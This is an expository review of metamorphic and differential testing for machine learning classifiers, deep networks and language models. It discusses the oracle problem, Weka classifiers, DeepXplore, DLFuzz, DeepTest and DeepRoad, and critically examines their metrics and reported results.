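# Metamorphic and Differential Testing of Deep Learning Models and Frameworks

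## Testing a program when the right answer is unknown

Metamorphic testing and differential testing are ways to look for faults in software when nobody knows the correct output. In a metamorphic test, a tester runs one program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. In a differential test, the tester runs the same input through two or more systems built for the same job and checks whether their outputs agree. Software engineers developed both methods for ordinary programs such as compilers and numerical routines. Researchers have since applied them to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, and to the libraries used to train and run those networks.

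### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is correct. Testers call the latter an oracle, and it may be a label, a specification or a human judge. Many programs have no oracle, or have one that is impractical to use, and this is called the oracle problem. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. To check one answer directly, a tester would have to generate every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of points. Murphy (2008), in *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications*, puts machine learning programs in the same class and quotes Elaine Weyuker's 1982 observation that people write such programs to find the answer in the first place. An image classifier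 may come with thousands of labelled test pictures, but testers can use those labels to check its output only on those pictures.

### Metamorphic relations

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in their report *Metamorphic Testing*, which starts from tests that a program has already passed. In one example, a program looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, but a fault makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, it correctly returns position 6, and most testers would have stopped there. Chen, Cheung and Yiu used this output to pick the next inputs. The neighbours of 25 are 18 and 40, so the program should find them at positions 5 and 7, but it finds neither.

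The general form is an implication. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

Here f is the function that the program should compute, R_i is a relation between inputs, and R_o is a relation between outputs. If the inputs satisfy R_i, the outputs must satisfy R_o. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input so that R_i holds, runs the program on both, and reports a violation if R_o fails. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues also requires the relation to be a necessary property of f, meaning that it follows logically from the definition of f. A violation proves the program faulty only if the relation meets this requirement.

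The identity sin(x) = sin(π − x) makes a small worked case. The input relation is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output relation is f(x₂) = f(x₁). Suppose a programmer has approximated the sine by x − x³/6, the first two terms of its power series. For the source input π/6 the program returns about 0.4997, and for the follow-up input 5π/6 it returns about −0.373. The two outputs should be equal, so the program is faulty, and the tester needed no table of sines to find out. (Both values should be 0.5. Nearly all of the error is in the follow-up output, but the test gives no hint of that.)

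Suppose another programmer makes a sign error, and the program returns −sin(x). The relation sin(π − x) = sin(x) still holds for every x, because −sin(π − x) = −sin(x), although almost every output is wrong. More relations do not help much. Murphy tests a sine routine with sin(x + 2π) = sin(x) and sin(−x) = −sin(x), and the faulty program satisfies both, as well as sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. Checking a single known value, sin(π/2) = 1, reveals the error. Trained models also make errors that satisfy every relation a tester has thought of, but known correct values are usually harder to find for them.

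Rounding complicates even this simple case. A computer stores π to a limited number of digits, so a correct routine can return slightly different values for x and π − x. Murphy's sample code checks whether its sine outputs are exactly equal, so it could flag a correct routine as faulty. A tester of numerical code has to choose a tolerance loose enough to allow for rounding but tight enough to catch small faults.

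The method has a good record on ordinary software. The 2018 review reports that the method exposed new faults in three of the seven programs of the Siemens suite, which testing researchers had been studying for twenty years. Tests based on one simple relation found over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers.

### Invariance and directional relations

Many relations, like the sine identity, require the output to stay the same, and a test of such a relation is called an invariance test. In a directional test, the change to the input should move the output in a known direction. Cho and colleagues' catalogue of language relations includes both kinds. Replacing a word with a synonym should leave a sentence's sentiment unchanged, while adding an emphasising adverb should strengthen the sentiment. CheckList, an earlier method for testing language models, had already named both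 types of test.

Invariance and directional tests miss different errors. A classifier that returns "positive" for every sentence passes every invariance test but fails a directional test with a strict inequality. A directional test doesn't check the size of the change, however, so a sentiment score that rises only from 0.51 to 0.52 after a lot of praise is added will pass. Some relations are stricter than either kind and specify the new output exactly. In Murphy's example of a program that computes a standard deviation, doubling every number in the list should double the result.

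### Differential tests

A differential test runs two programs, P and Q, on the same input x and reports a disagreement if P(x) and Q(x) differ. A metamorphic test instead runs one program on a second input. Comparing two programs is the older idea. In 1981, Davis and Weyuker gave the name "pseudo-oracle" to an independent implementation that serves as a check.

If P(x) and Q(x) differ and x has only one correct answer, at least one program is wrong, and both may be. The test does not reveal which, as Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) point out in *Testing Deep Learning Models*. If x has two correct answers, P may return one and Q the other. For example, two route planners can return different routes, both of the shortest possible length. The tester can compare the lengths instead, since the shortest length has a single correct value. It is much less clear what to compare in two translations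 of a sentence or two summaries of an article.

Agreement between P and Q is weak evidence that they are correct, since they may share a mistake. Murphy notes that the same developers may have written both programs, and that even separate groups of developers are prone to the same types of error. Two networks trained on the same pictures have even more in common. Sometimes there is no second program, which rules out differential testing but not metamorphic testing.

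### What changes when the program is learned

A programmer can state exactly what a sorting routine must do, but engineers train a network to recognise sharks from examples because nobody can define a photograph of a shark in terms of pixels. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, stress that such a program infers its rules from data and has no complete specification. Its metamorphic relations are therefore less certain than the sine identity, which follows from the definition of the sine. Expecting a mirrored photograph to keep its label is a judgement about the task, and it is sound for sharks but not for the letters b and d. Ahuja and colleagues show a network, distributed with the PyTorch library, that labels a photograph "white shark" and its mirror image "washbasin". It is easy to judge that the label should not change in this case, but such judgements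 are often harder.

Developers also expect some error when they release a model. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy mislabels one picture in twenty. One violation therefore shows that an output is wrong, but does not necessarily warrant a search for a bug. The share of violations over many inputs is more useful, especially if it changes. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, advises developers to track that share by rerunning the same relations whenever the model or its instructions change.

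Several outputs may be acceptable for one input. Terragni lists this among the features that make large language models hard to test, along with open-ended output, sensitivity to context and non-determinism, which means that the same input can yield different outputs on different runs. Even the most trivial relation can fail under non-determinism. One relation in the catalogue by Cho and colleagues involves no transformation and requires only that the model give the same output when it receives the same input twice.

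Finally, a wrong output may come from the model or from the deep learning library that runs it, which are separate targets for testing. The model consists of the numbers that training produced, while the library, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, is ordinary code written by people. If the shark network has learned a bad rule, it can output "washbasin" even when the library carries out every multiplication correctly. A bug in the library can also make a good model give wrong answers.

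Frameworks and models need different tests. A matrix multiplication has one correct result, up to rounding, so when two libraries disagree on it by more than the tolerance, at least one has a fault that a programmer can find and fix. When two models disagree about a blurred photograph, there may be no line of code to correct, and any repair would involve more or different training. It is hard to tell from the output alone which kind of problem has occurred. Ben Braiek and Khomh observe that with n possible faults in the data and m in the model, a tester faces n × m combinations before counting faults in the code.

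### Classifiers before deep learning

The first metamorphic tests of machine learning targeted the code. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) sorted the relations that learning programs tend to satisfy into six classes, according to how the tester changes the data: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling the data, reversing its order, adding an element or removing one.

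Shuffling the training data changed the results of SVM-Light, a program that learns to separate classes by finding the widest margin between them. In theory, the order of the data should make no difference, but SVM-Light works through the data in chunks and stops once the improvement falls below a threshold, so it may never reach the true optimum. Murphy calls this a deviation from expected behaviour, which seems fair, since the programmers had traded exactness for speed. The same study found two defects in PAYL, a network intrusion detector, without access to its source code. PAYL raised the wrong type of alert in one case and failed to raise an alert in the other.

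In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (2010; journal version 2011), Xie, Ho and colleagues examined more closely which relations a correct program must satisfy. They tested two classifiers in Weka, a popular open-source toolkit. One was k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new case the most common label among the k most similar training examples. The other was naive Bayes, which computes the probability of each label from the attributes, treating them as independent.

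One of their eleven relations permutes the class labels. If the tester swaps the names "A" and "B" throughout the training data, a prediction of "A" should become "B". Weka violated this relation in both classifiers because it broke ties by choosing whichever label came first. Xie and colleagues did not count this as a defect in k-nearest neighbours, because the program has to return something and the algorithm has no rule for breaking ties. They did count it as a defect in naive Bayes, where they regarded the relation as a necessary property.

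Another relation requires the prediction to stay the same when the tester removes a class that the program did not predict, but a correct k-nearest neighbours program can violate it. With k = 7, for example, three neighbours labelled A, two labelled B and two labelled C give the prediction A. If the tester deletes every B from the training data, the two next-nearest examples become neighbours. If both are C, the prediction correctly changes to C, by four votes to three. Xie and colleagues therefore set aside five of the eleven relations for general k-nearest neighbours, because violating one of them could surprise a user but did not prove a fault.

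K-nearest neighbours satisfied every relation it had to, but naive Bayes did not. Weka rounded the attribute values, so rescaling an attribute could change the prediction when it should have had no effect. Weka also gave labels that never occurred in the training data a probability above zero, which was 1/14 (about 7 per cent) with eight examples and six possible labels. Xie and colleagues list this among the defects, but it is better described as a disputed design choice. It came from a standard statistical correction that Weka applied by default, and they proposed making it optional.

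Their most persuasive result is that measuring accuracy can fail to reveal a bug. They planted small faults in the code and ran cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and measures error on the rest. One fault made each attribute's contribution to a distance overwrite the previous one. On well-separated classes, the faulty k-nearest-neighbours program had an error rate of 1.55 per cent. The original's rate was 0.06 per cent, but without that comparison nobody would have suspected a bug. Six of the relations detected it. Five faulty versions of naive Bayes had exactly the same error rate as the correct program.

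### The four results of a test

A metamorphic or differential test may or may not report a problem, and the program may or may not have a fault, so there are four possible results.

| | There is a fault | There is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| **The test reports a violation or disagreement** | True failure reported | False positive |
| **The test reports nothing** | Missed error | Correct pass |

False positives have several sources. The relation may not be a necessary property, as with the deleted class. The comparison may be too strict, as with rounding or two acceptable translations. The transformation may also change the right answer. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier should change its label. Such a follow-up input is invalid unless the test allows for the change. A count of violations is hard to interpret unless someone inspects each reported case to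 estimate how many are false positives.

Missed errors are harder to count because they look the same to the tester as correct passes. One way to estimate them is to plant known faults and see how many the tests expose. Xie and colleagues ran 300 random source inputs against 24 faulty versions of k-nearest neighbours and 26 of naive Bayes, and their relations exposed 19 and 20 of them respectively. Of the eleven faults left undetected, seven were beyond the reach of these tests, mostly because no test executed the altered code, and the relations missed the other four. On average, a pair of source and follow-up inputs revealed a violation only about 4 per cent of the time for k-nearest neighbours and 11 per cent for naive Bayes, so the method depended on running many pairs. Each fault was also a single small coding error planted in a correct program, and a trained network has no correct version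 in which to plant one.

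## DeepXplore and inputs on which similar networks disagree

A trained network has no correct version to compare it with, but other networks often do the same job. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses such networks for differential testing. It takes an input on which several networks agree and changes it in small steps until one network gives a different answer from the rest. In one example from the paper, a self-driving network correctly steers left at a bend, but steers right into the guardrail when the same picture is slightly darker.

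Pei and colleagues wanted to improve on two existing kinds of test. People have to label ordinary test pictures by hand, and a random sample of pictures contains few rare conditions. Adversarial examples need no new labels because the tester changes each picture too slightly for anyone to see, but this rules out visible changes such as shadows or dirt. Pei and colleagues argued that a tester with several networks can make visible changes and treat disagreement among them as the sign of an error.

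### The joint objective

The search starts from a seed, which is an unlabelled input that all the networks put in the same class, c. The program picks one network at random, F_j, and a neuron n that no test has yet activated. It then changes the input x so as to increase

obj(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that x belongs to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of the neuron. The objective rises when the other networks' confidence in c increases, when the chosen network's confidence in c decreases, and when the neuron's output grows. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the last two terms.

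When engineers train a network, they calculate how its error depends on the network's internal weights and adjust the weights. DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and calculates how its objective depends on the input, for example on each pixel of an image. This calculation gives the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. DeepXplore moves the input a step in that direction and repeats the calculation. Once the chosen network's label differs from that of the others, it saves the input and goes on to the next seed. This method requires access to the networks' weights, so a tester cannot apply it to a model available only as an online service.

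Suppose that networks A and B sort pictures into cars and faces, and that the program has picked B to push away from "car". The program may only brighten or darken the whole picture. Let λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the values Pei and colleagues used for images, and let a neuron count as active above 0.25. The other numbers are invented.

| | A's confidence in "car" | B's confidence in "car" | Neuron output | Objective |
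|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 − 0.90 + 0.010 = 0.060 |
| Step 1 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.93 − 0.72 + 0.018 = 0.228 |
| Step 2 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.88 − 0.46 + 0.027 = 0.447 |

At the seed, one extra unit of brightness lowers A's confidence by 0.002 and B's by 0.018, and raises the neuron's output by 0.008. The slope of the objective is therefore −0.002 + 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.008 = 0.0168. Because the slope is positive, the program brightens the picture by ten units, which gives the second row. After another step, B's confidence in "car" is 0.46, so B now labels the picture "face" while A still labels it "car", and the program saves it. The neuron has also passed its threshold. The calculation doesn't use the picture's true class.

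### Neuron coverage

The neuron term comes from an analogy with ordinary software, where testers measure how much of the code their tests execute. That measure is uninformative for a network. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs executed every line of each network's code but activated at most about a third of its neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input pushes above a chosen threshold t. For a set of neurons N and a set of test inputs T,

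NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|.

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" where the surrounding text means "for at least one x". Suppose a network has eight neurons, one picture activates five of them, and a second picture activates four, including two of the same five. Together the pictures cover seven of the eight neurons, but the printed formula would give two out of eight, and adding more tests could never raise that figure.

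Rewarding coverage increased it only slightly. Pei and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 handwritten digits three times with the reward (λ₂ = 1) and three times without it (λ₂ = 0). The reward raised coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of differences found by 10 to 14 per cent. They considered this worthwhile because the generated images became more diverse, but they measured diversity as the distance between each generated image and its seed. The program could only change the brightness here, so a greater distance meant a lighter or darker picture, which is weak evidence of a new kind of error. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites later studies that found no correlation between neuron coverage and a network's robustness.

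### Constraints on the changes

Following the gradient freely could produce a picture no camera would take, so DeepXplore modifies the gradient before each step. Under the lighting constraint, every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount. One occlusion constraint confines the changes to a single rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens. Another adds many tiny black patches to imitate dirt.

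DeepXplore follows different rules when it changes inputs to the malware detectors. The Android networks read a list of features, each present or absent in an app. DeepXplore may add features to the manifest, the file where an app declares its permissions and components, but may not remove any. This leaves the app's code unchanged and preserves its functions. For PDF files, DeepXplore follows limits on each feature from an earlier study of how attackers evade detectors.

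Some of these constraints preserve an input's correct label more reliably than others. A malicious app with a few extra manifest entries is still malicious, so a network that classifies it as harmless is wrong. The image constraints are weaker, because an image can be almost blank even if its pixel values stay between 0 and 255, and a rectangle can cover the stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

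### What the search found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, using 2,000 random seeds per run.

| Dataset | Task | Differences found per network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| ImageNet | Classifying photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Udacity driving data | Choosing a steering angle | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal | Detecting malicious PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
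| Drebin | Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 for all three |

The search took about a second on a laptop to find each input on which the networks disagreed. The digit networks classified 98.3 to 99.0 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, yet a small change in lighting made them disagree on many inputs.

To see how similar two networks could be before the search failed, Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, with slightly different versions of itself. When the training sets differed by one image, DeepXplore found no input on which the networks disagreed within 1,000 iterations. When they differed by 100 images, it needed 616 iterations on average, and with 10,000 it needed 257. Changing the architecture by adding one filter (a small pattern detector) to each layer had a stronger effect, lowering the average to 70. The failed search does not prove that the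 two networks agree on every input. This matters when a tester compares a model with its compressed copy, because the two are designed to be similar.

DeepXplore also used the generated images for further training. It added 100 of them to the 60,000 original digits, labelled each with the class that most of the networks gave it, and retrained three networks. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 per cent more than it did with 100 random or adversarial images. The upper figure can't be a gain over the original networks on the standard test images, because the least accurate of the three had already reached 98.3 per cent, which left room for only 1.7 points.

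### From disagreement to error

Pei and colleagues counted differences between networks, which they describe as "thousands of incorrect corner case behaviors". They report no human inspection of the generated inputs. A difference implies an error only if the input still has exactly one right answer. An altered picture may have become unrecognisable, and a car can often follow a bend safely at slightly different steering angles.

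*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how often generated images are unrecognisable. It used a network trained to produce realistic images and searched that network's output for images on which two classifiers disagreed. The search needs only the classifiers' outputs. Three people judged samples of several hundred images from each setting, and an image counted as valid if at least two accepted it. For digits, 80 to 91 per cent were valid. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 71 and 78 per cent were. An older program, DRfuzz, which alters existing images, did worse, at 75 to 82 per cent for digits and 58 and 67 per cent for photographs. Both programs had already used an automatic check to remove unrealistic images. DeepXplore changes images in different ways, so these rates do not apply to it directly, but they make it hard to accept a count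 of errors when nobody has inspected the images.

DeepXplore labels images for retraining by majority vote, treating the network that disagrees as wrong. The vote is not fully independent, because the objective used to generate the images keeps the other networks confident in the seed's original class, so the majority usually chooses that class. In effect, the method assumes that the networks classified the seed correctly and that changing the image did not change its correct label.

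A split vote is also poor evidence by itself. Suppose three networks sort files into malicious and harmless, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that two are right and one is wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the probability that one is right and two are wrong is 3p(1 − p)². Given a split, the majority is therefore right with probability

p²(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²] = p.

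So on inputs where the networks disagree, the majority is no more reliable than a single network. Here, p is the accuracy on inputs that the program has pushed towards a disagreement, which may be much lower than the accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Pei and colleagues thought it unlikely that all the networks would make the same mistake, because developers usually build and train them independently. Figures from Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest otherwise. Two of their digit networks mislabelled 74 and 50 of 10,000 test images and disagreed on 82. They would have disagreed on 124 if they had never been wrong on the same image, so both mislabelled at least 21 of the same images. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share fewer than one.

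The inference is much safer when the tester knows that one network is sound. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues trained one network on correctly labelled digits and a second on data in which 30 per cent of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated images that the first network labelled 9 and the second labelled 1, then searched the training data for the most similar images. The search identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled examples.

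The number of differences is an even poorer guide to the number of distinct faults. Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to one picture can produce many differences with the same root cause. In the experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, the count for one pair of photograph classifiers rose from about 81,000 after one hour to 156,000 after two and 201,000 after three, although the classifiers did not change. A search that rewarded disagreement alone found 109,000 differences in an hour, but its images scored less than a third as high on one measure of diversity. Grouping the differences by cause is also difficult, because a network has no agreed unit of fault comparable to a wrong line of code.

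### DLFuzz and testing with one network

DeepXplore needs several networks for the same task, which a tester may not have. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one network, and compares its label for a picture with its label for a slightly altered copy. Guo and colleagues call the method differential fuzzing, where fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs. By the definitions used here, it is an invariance test, because it uses one network and two related inputs.

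DLFuzz's objective resembles DeepXplore's. It adds up the network's confidence in the classes ranked just below the original one (four by default) and subtracts the network's confidence in the original class. It then adds a weighted sum of the outputs of ten neurons, chosen to raise coverage. DLFuzz keeps altered copies of an image that increase coverage and alters them further, so it can produce several failures from a single image.

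Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on the digit and photograph networks from *DeepXplore*, using 20 pictures per network. DLFuzz produced more failures on every network, ranging from 47 against DeepXplore's 20 to 89 against 13. Several failures can come from the same picture, so a higher count doesn't show that the network fails on more pictures. DLFuzz was about 20 per cent faster on average, but slower on the largest network, where choosing among 94,056 neurons took a long time.

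Guo and colleagues checked the validity of their altered pictures better than *DeepXplore* did. They looked at all 366 and found none whose true class had changed, although they were judging their own results. They preserved the classes by keeping the changes too small to see, so their method does not cover the shadows and dirt that DeepXplore was designed to test.

### Disagreement among language models

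Researchers have since compared large language models in a similar way, usually by generating many questions and keeping those that the models answer differently. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 410,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

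Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of two values. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 2 and the other six score 5. They report substantial divergence in more than 70,000 cases.

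These requests often have no single right answer, so Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in the specification that sets out how a model should behave. They checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges. All five models failed the check on 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1 per cent of the requests where they disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, it is plausible that the rules conflict or are unclear, and Zhang and colleagues found examples of both when they read the cases.

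The size of the effect depends heavily on the judges. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority vote of the judges, but 49.4 per cent when a single judge's objection counted as a failure. Each pair of judges agreed on only about 70 per cent of cases. Majority voting is now used to judge the answers instead of labelling the inputs, and its results still need to be checked against human judgement.

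*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) provides such a check for a task with human labels. Three language models classified 825 utterances that experts had already labelled, and a majority vote combined their answers. Accuracy fell as the models disagreed more. The researchers also told models to imitate particular experts in order to vary the answers, but the answers varied little. Models from different companies differed more than models from the same company, so they are better candidates for a differential test.

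Disagreement can also mislead when the second model is no better than the first. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), one model answers a question and a second model processes the answer to produce a disagreement score. The score was useful for many pairs of similar size from different families. But in one test on trivia questions, where a Mistral model and a Qwen model differed in accuracy by only one percentage point, the score had an AUROC of 0.42. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer and a random right answer in the correct order, so 0.42 is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

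*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats a disagreement between models as a reason to investigate and relies on stronger evidence to decide which result is wrong. Its test system stores every model's result on every item, so finding disagreements requires no new runs. One disagreement, found when the researchers tried a second model only because it might be cheaper, exposed a faulty translation that the system had accepted.

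## DeepTest, Apollo and altered inputs for driving models

A steering network takes a picture from a car's front camera and returns the angle at which to turn the wheels. DeepXplore tested such networks by comparing three of them. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest to test one network at a time. It alters a picture of the road, for example by adding rain, and checks whether the network still steers in roughly the same direction. Other researchers have since run metamorphic tests on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and on the software that finds cars and pedestrians in its data.

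### How DeepTest alters a picture

DeepTest alters images in nine ways. It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel, and contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. It can also shift, scale, shear or rotate the image, which Tian and colleagues intended to imitate a camera in a different position. Shifts ranged from 10 to 100 pixels horizontally and vertically at once, and rotations from 3 to 30 degrees. The other three alterations are blur, fog and rain, with the last two built from Photoshop effects.

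The networks were Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a contest held by Udacity, an online school. Different alterations activated different neurons, so Tian and colleagues combined them to raise neuron coverage. There are too many combinations to try them all, and DeepTest uses a greedy search instead:

1. Take a picture, pick two alterations and their settings at random, and apply both.
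2. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier picture activated, save it, and try those two alterations again before picking new ones.
3. Add the saved picture to the pile of pictures to alter further.
4. After a fixed number of failures, go on to the next picture in the pile.

The search raises coverage efficiently. A hundred original pictures activated 46 per cent of the neurons in Chauffeur's image-processing part. Applying single alterations to them produced 7,000 pictures and raised coverage to 75 per cent, while the search reached 88 per cent with only 254 pictures.

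However, the search rewards newly active neurons, whether or not the steering is bad. Tian and colleagues defend this by showing that coverage is correlated with the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo, so the argument is weak for two of the three networks. The search also alters pictures that it has already altered, and after a few rounds a picture can differ greatly from the original.

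### The choice of tolerance

Ideally, the steering angle should not change at all. If θ₀ is the network's output for the original picture and θ_t its output for the altered one, the relation is θ_t = θ₀. This is too strict, since more than one angle can be safe. Tian and colleagues therefore used

(θ̂ᵢ − θ_tᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig, where MSE_orig = (1/n) Σᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θ_oᵢ)².

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human label for picture i, θ_oᵢ is the network's output for the original, and θ_tᵢ is its output for the altered version. MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the originals, and λ is a number the tester chooses.

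This relation needs a human label for every picture, so DeepTest loses one of the main advantages of metamorphic testing. It also no longer compares the two outputs directly. The output for the original picture matters only as part of an average, which can produce odd results. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, with angles scaled so that the maximum of 25 degrees equals 1. If the errors are on that scale, λ = 5 allows an error of √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or 13.7 degrees. On a straight road labelled 0 degrees, a network that steers 15 degrees to the right with or without rain violates the relation, although the rain made no difference. But a network that swings from 12 degrees left to 12 degrees right when the rain starts satisfies the relation.

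Most of the violations were probably not old errors of this kind. The original versions of the pictures that violated the relation had a mean squared error of 0.035, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 5 degrees. The altered versions had a mean squared error of 0.41, but that figure is less informative because the test selected them for their large errors.

The number of violations depends heavily on λ. The table shows the totals for all three networks, along with the error that each λ allows Chauffeur, calculated as above.

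| λ | Error allowed for Chauffeur | Violations, simple alterations | Violations, fog | Violations, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 3 | 10.6° | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

A low λ produces false positives. If a network's errors followed a normal distribution, about 32 per cent of the unaltered pictures would violate the relation at λ = 1, about 2.5 per cent at λ = 5 and 0.16 per cent at λ = 10. A high λ misses errors, since at λ = 10 Chauffeur can be wrong by more than three quarters of its maximum angle without violating the relation. By simple geometry, even an error of 13.7 degrees held for one second at 30 km/h would move a car with 2.8 metres between its axles nearly 3 metres to the side.

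The tolerance also grows with the network's error. At λ = 5, Rambo can be off by up to 12.5 degrees without a violation, while Epoch, whose mean squared error was twice as high, can be off by up to 17.7 degrees. This makes it awkward to compare networks by their violations, because the least accurate network has the loosest tolerance. A fixed tolerance in degrees would avoid this problem, but testers would still have to justify the value they chose.

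### How many violations were real

Tian and colleagues recognised that some alterations change the correct steering angle. Their example is a 30-degree rotation, after which nobody can define the correct angle without looking at the picture. They therefore added a filter for the simple alterations. It keeps an alteration at a given setting only if the network's mean squared error on all pictures altered that way is within ε of its error on the originals. The 330 violations in the table are those left with ε = 0.03.

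The filter uses the errors of the network under test to determine which tests are fair. If the network steers badly on almost every picture with a certain amount of blur, its average error at that setting is high, and the filter discards the setting along with all the genuine failures found there. The filter therefore keeps alterations that the network usually handles well.

Tian and colleagues then looked at the violations for λ = 5 and counted each one as a false positive if the network's angle was safe.

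| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple alterations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 (8.2%) |
| Combinations from the search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 (5.6%) |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 (3.1%) |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 (0.8%) |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 (2.1%) |

Among the simple alterations, brightness changes caused 144 violations, shifts 56, contrast changes 43, blur 41, shearing 23, rotation 13 and scaling 10. Tian and colleagues do not report false positives separately for these alterations.

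The overall false-positive rate of 2.1 per cent largely reflects one combination, Rambo in fog, which produced 4,112 violations, or 65 per cent of the total. Without it the rate is 4.6 per cent, and for Rambo in rain 11 of the 27 violations were false positives. The 4,112 violations may also share a single cause. The researchers judged their own results and describe these judgements as subjective and approximate. They inspected only violations, so there is no estimate of the errors that the test missed.

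### Rotations and shifts

Rotating a picture by 30 degrees imitates a camera that has tipped sideways. A point on the road that was 100 pixels directly above another is now 50 pixels to the side of it, so a straight road appears to lean. A driver who knew that the camera had tipped would steer as before. The network receives only the picture, which doesn't show whether the camera has tipped, so it is hard to call its output wrong. A 3-degree rotation moves the same point sideways by only about 5 pixels. A loose camera mount could easily cause that, so it makes a reasonable test.

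Shifts are more of a problem, because a shifted picture can look like the view from a car that has gone off course. If a camera sees 60 degrees across 640 pixels, turning the car about 10 degrees to the left moves the middle of the scene about 100 pixels to the right. A car pointing 10 degrees away from the road should steer back, so a network that changes its steering angle after a 100-pixel shift may be right, but DeepTest's relation would count the change as an error. Tian and colleagues show a picture shifted by 50 pixels each way as one of their false positives, because Epoch's steering angle for it was safe.

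Many of the large rotations and shifts are therefore invalid inputs. The filter probably removed a good share of them, since only Epoch has rotation violations left and Rambo has no shift violations. But Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to combinations from the search, because they could not separate the effects of several alterations on one image. The 820 violations from these combinations could include rotations and shifts of any size in the range, so they are less convincing than the fog and rain violations, where the road stays in the same place.

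Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch with two thirds of the fog and rain pictures and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original pictures. This is less impressive than it looks because the pictures were split at random and came from a video, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Many test pictures must therefore have had close copies in the training set. Both sets also used the same Photoshop fog.

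### DeepRoad's generated weather

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) criticized the quality of DeepTest's simulated weather. DeepTest's fog looks like smoke mixed into a dimmed picture, and its rain is lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain tends to wet the camera and blur the view. When a network changes its steering angle on such a picture, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault. Simple filters also can't produce snow, because it looks different on a road than on a tree.

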